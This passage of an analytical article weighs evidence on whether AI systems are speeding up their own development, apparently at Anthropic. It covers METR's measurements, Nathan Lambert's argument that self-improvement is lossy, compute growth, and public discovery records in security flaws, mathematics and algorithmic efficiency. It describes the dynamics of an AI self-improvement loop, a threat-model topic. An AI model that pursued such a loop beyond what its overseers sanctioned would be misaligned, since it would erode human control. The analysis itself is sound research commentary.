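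The two attributions may also suit different questions. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made them more useful, then neither gain would have happened without AI, and it is reasonable to credit AI with both. But a prediction of what the same AI would do with a fixed stock of chips has to leave out the gain from the extra chips, so Tadepalli's attribution is better for judging a closed loop.

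### Losses in judgement and organisation

Some researchers had expected AI to speed up its own development without the gains compounding. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that runaway improvement has three requirements: models must keep producing better models, each must bring a larger gain than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects friction to weaken all three, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

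Much of the friction comes from the judgement that research requires. An agent like Karpathy's autoresearch can lower a single error score, but people don't always find the model with the better score more useful. A leading model has to do well on many measures. Lambert thinks the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, where improving one task can easily make others worse.

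Organisations also lose some of the gain. The queue for human code review at Anthropic is a small example. Building a leading model takes many teams and a lot of unwritten intuition, and Lambert expects more agents and compute to bring more repetition. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each step towards understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

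METR's findings partly support this. They indicate that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". In a passage that Kwa quotes, Anthropic had said in April that the acceleration was in engineering rather than research judgement. But if Claude really went from leading under 1 per cent of research work to leading 26 per cent in six months, the need for human judgement is not a fixed barrier.

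Even linear progress on a capability index takes exponentially growing effective compute, and METR found that the index was rising faster than before. Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress, so this doesn't refute him. A second year of even faster progress would be much harder for him to explain.

### Discoveries outside the company

If AI were speeding up research in general, public records of discoveries should also show a speedup. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for a change of pace around January 2026 in three fields.

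Security flaws showed the sharpest rise. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI had demonstrably found at least 18 of those. The number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit grew much less, so many of the new finds may matter little. METR also saw some acceleration in mathematics, and that acceleration has since become far clearer. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months.

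METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency, the area where progress would help self-improvement most. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained around 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013. Another record comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware, which comes close to the conditions of a software-only loop. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but AI had contributed only five of the improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the total.

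METR found this puzzling, given how much people had written about AI as an optimiser. One possible reason is that people have spent far more money on looking for security flaws. Another is that companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret. Public models may also be worse at this work than the companies' internal ones. For instance, Anthropic limited the help that Claude Fable 5 gives with developing frontier language models.

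The public record is therefore weak evidence against acceleration inside Anthropic, but stronger evidence that skill at coding does not automatically produce better algorithms. Experts have worked on Stockfish and the training contest for years, as they have on LLVM, so the remaining improvements may be hard to find.

### One year with more chips

At Anthropic, improvements clearly feed back into the ability to make more of them, a link that was weak in Engelbart's laboratory. Better Claude models do more of the research on the next ones, and the company's models have probably improved faster as a result. But few of the other inputs have stayed fixed, because Anthropic has added staff and chips throughout and also draws on research and data from the rest of the world.

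Growing hardware helps research even if nobody becomes more productive. Kwa puts the growth of compute at about threefold a year. With compute weighted at 0.45, that growth alone multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, every year. If the stock of chips were fixed, AI would have to make researchers another 2.5 times as productive each year to replace this contribution.

The record is also too short to tell a one-off speed-up from a compounding one. If progress jumped to 1.9 times its old pace in October 2025 and stayed there, the year's total would be the same as if the pace had risen steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old one. Only the steady rise would look like compounding. Telling the two apart would require comparing the first half of the year with the second, and METR's interval for the whole year is already too wide for that.

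METR looked for future limits and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. The forecast is for a company that can keep adding chips, so it could be right even if the self-improvement loop would stall without them. The missing estimates of algorithmic progress would help more, especially alongside figures for research compute in the same months, because they would show whether each unit of research was still producing as much as before.
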